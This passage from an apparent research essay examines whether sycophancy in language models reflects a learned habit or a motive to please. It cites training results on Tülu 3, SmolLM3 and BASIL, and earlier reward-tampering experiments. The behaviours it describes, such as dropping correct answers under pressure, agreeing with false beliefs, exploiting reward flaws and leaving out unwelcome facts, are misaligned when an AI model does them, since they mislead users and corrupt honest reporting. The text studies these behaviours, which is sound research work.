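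If developers penalise agreement, a habit of agreeing should weaken in the situations covered by training and in others the model treats as similar, whereas a model with a motive to please should switch to other ways of pleasing users. In either case, the penalty might reduce the score on one test while flattery continues in another form.

The effects of training spread beyond the behaviour it targets. Kumar and Chopra cite work by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training models to be warm can increase their agreement with false beliefs. A motive to please would explain this link, but people who write warmly may also agree more often, so a model could have learned the two together from their writing. Earlier experiments on reward tampering found that models trained to exploit easy flaws in their rewards, including through sycophancy, sometimes went on to exploit more serious ones.

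Yang and colleagues also found that one kind of sycophancy can fall while another rises. After Tülu 3 8B had learned to imitate example answers, it abandoned a correct answer under pressure 51 per cent of the time. The rest of its training reduced this to 46 per cent, while its agreement with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research rose from 85 to 94 per cent. Over the same stage of training, SmolLM3 3B went from abandoning correct answers 53 per cent of the time to 43 per cent, while its agreement with users' opinions stayed at 92 per cent.

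These training stages had many purposes, and their developers had not set out to penalise agreement. Tülu's scores might suggest that the model had found a new way to please, but training that rewarded correct answers more than independent opinions would also explain the pattern, without a motive. Both models are also small.

BASIL comes closer to a direct test. Its researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on 600 examples to give estimates consistent with its other probabilities, whether the prompt contained the user's opinion, another person's or none. Training reduced the user-specific shift from 1.163 to 0.120, but the shift caused by another person's opinion rose from near zero to 0.657, enough to move an estimate from 50 to 66 per cent. The total effect of the user's opinion fell by only about a third. When the researchers asked for each estimate five times, the total effect was larger after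 training than before.

They also trained the model by a second method, showing it pairs of estimates with the more consistent one marked as preferred. When they asked for each estimate five times, this method roughly halved the user-specific shift and barely changed the effect of another person's opinion. The outcome therefore depended on the training method, and reducing sycophancy towards users did not always come with greater deference to others.

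Where the influence did move, the model had become more responsive to the opinion of a stranger who was not in the conversation and couldn't approve of its answers. We would not expect this from a motive to please. It looks like a habit with a broader trigger, or a model that had learned to treat everyone's opinion as evidence. If the model had been looking for a new way to please the user after losing its reward for agreement, it might have begun to praise the user's questions, leave out unwelcome facts or change the subject to something the user had done well, even though training had never rewarded any of these.
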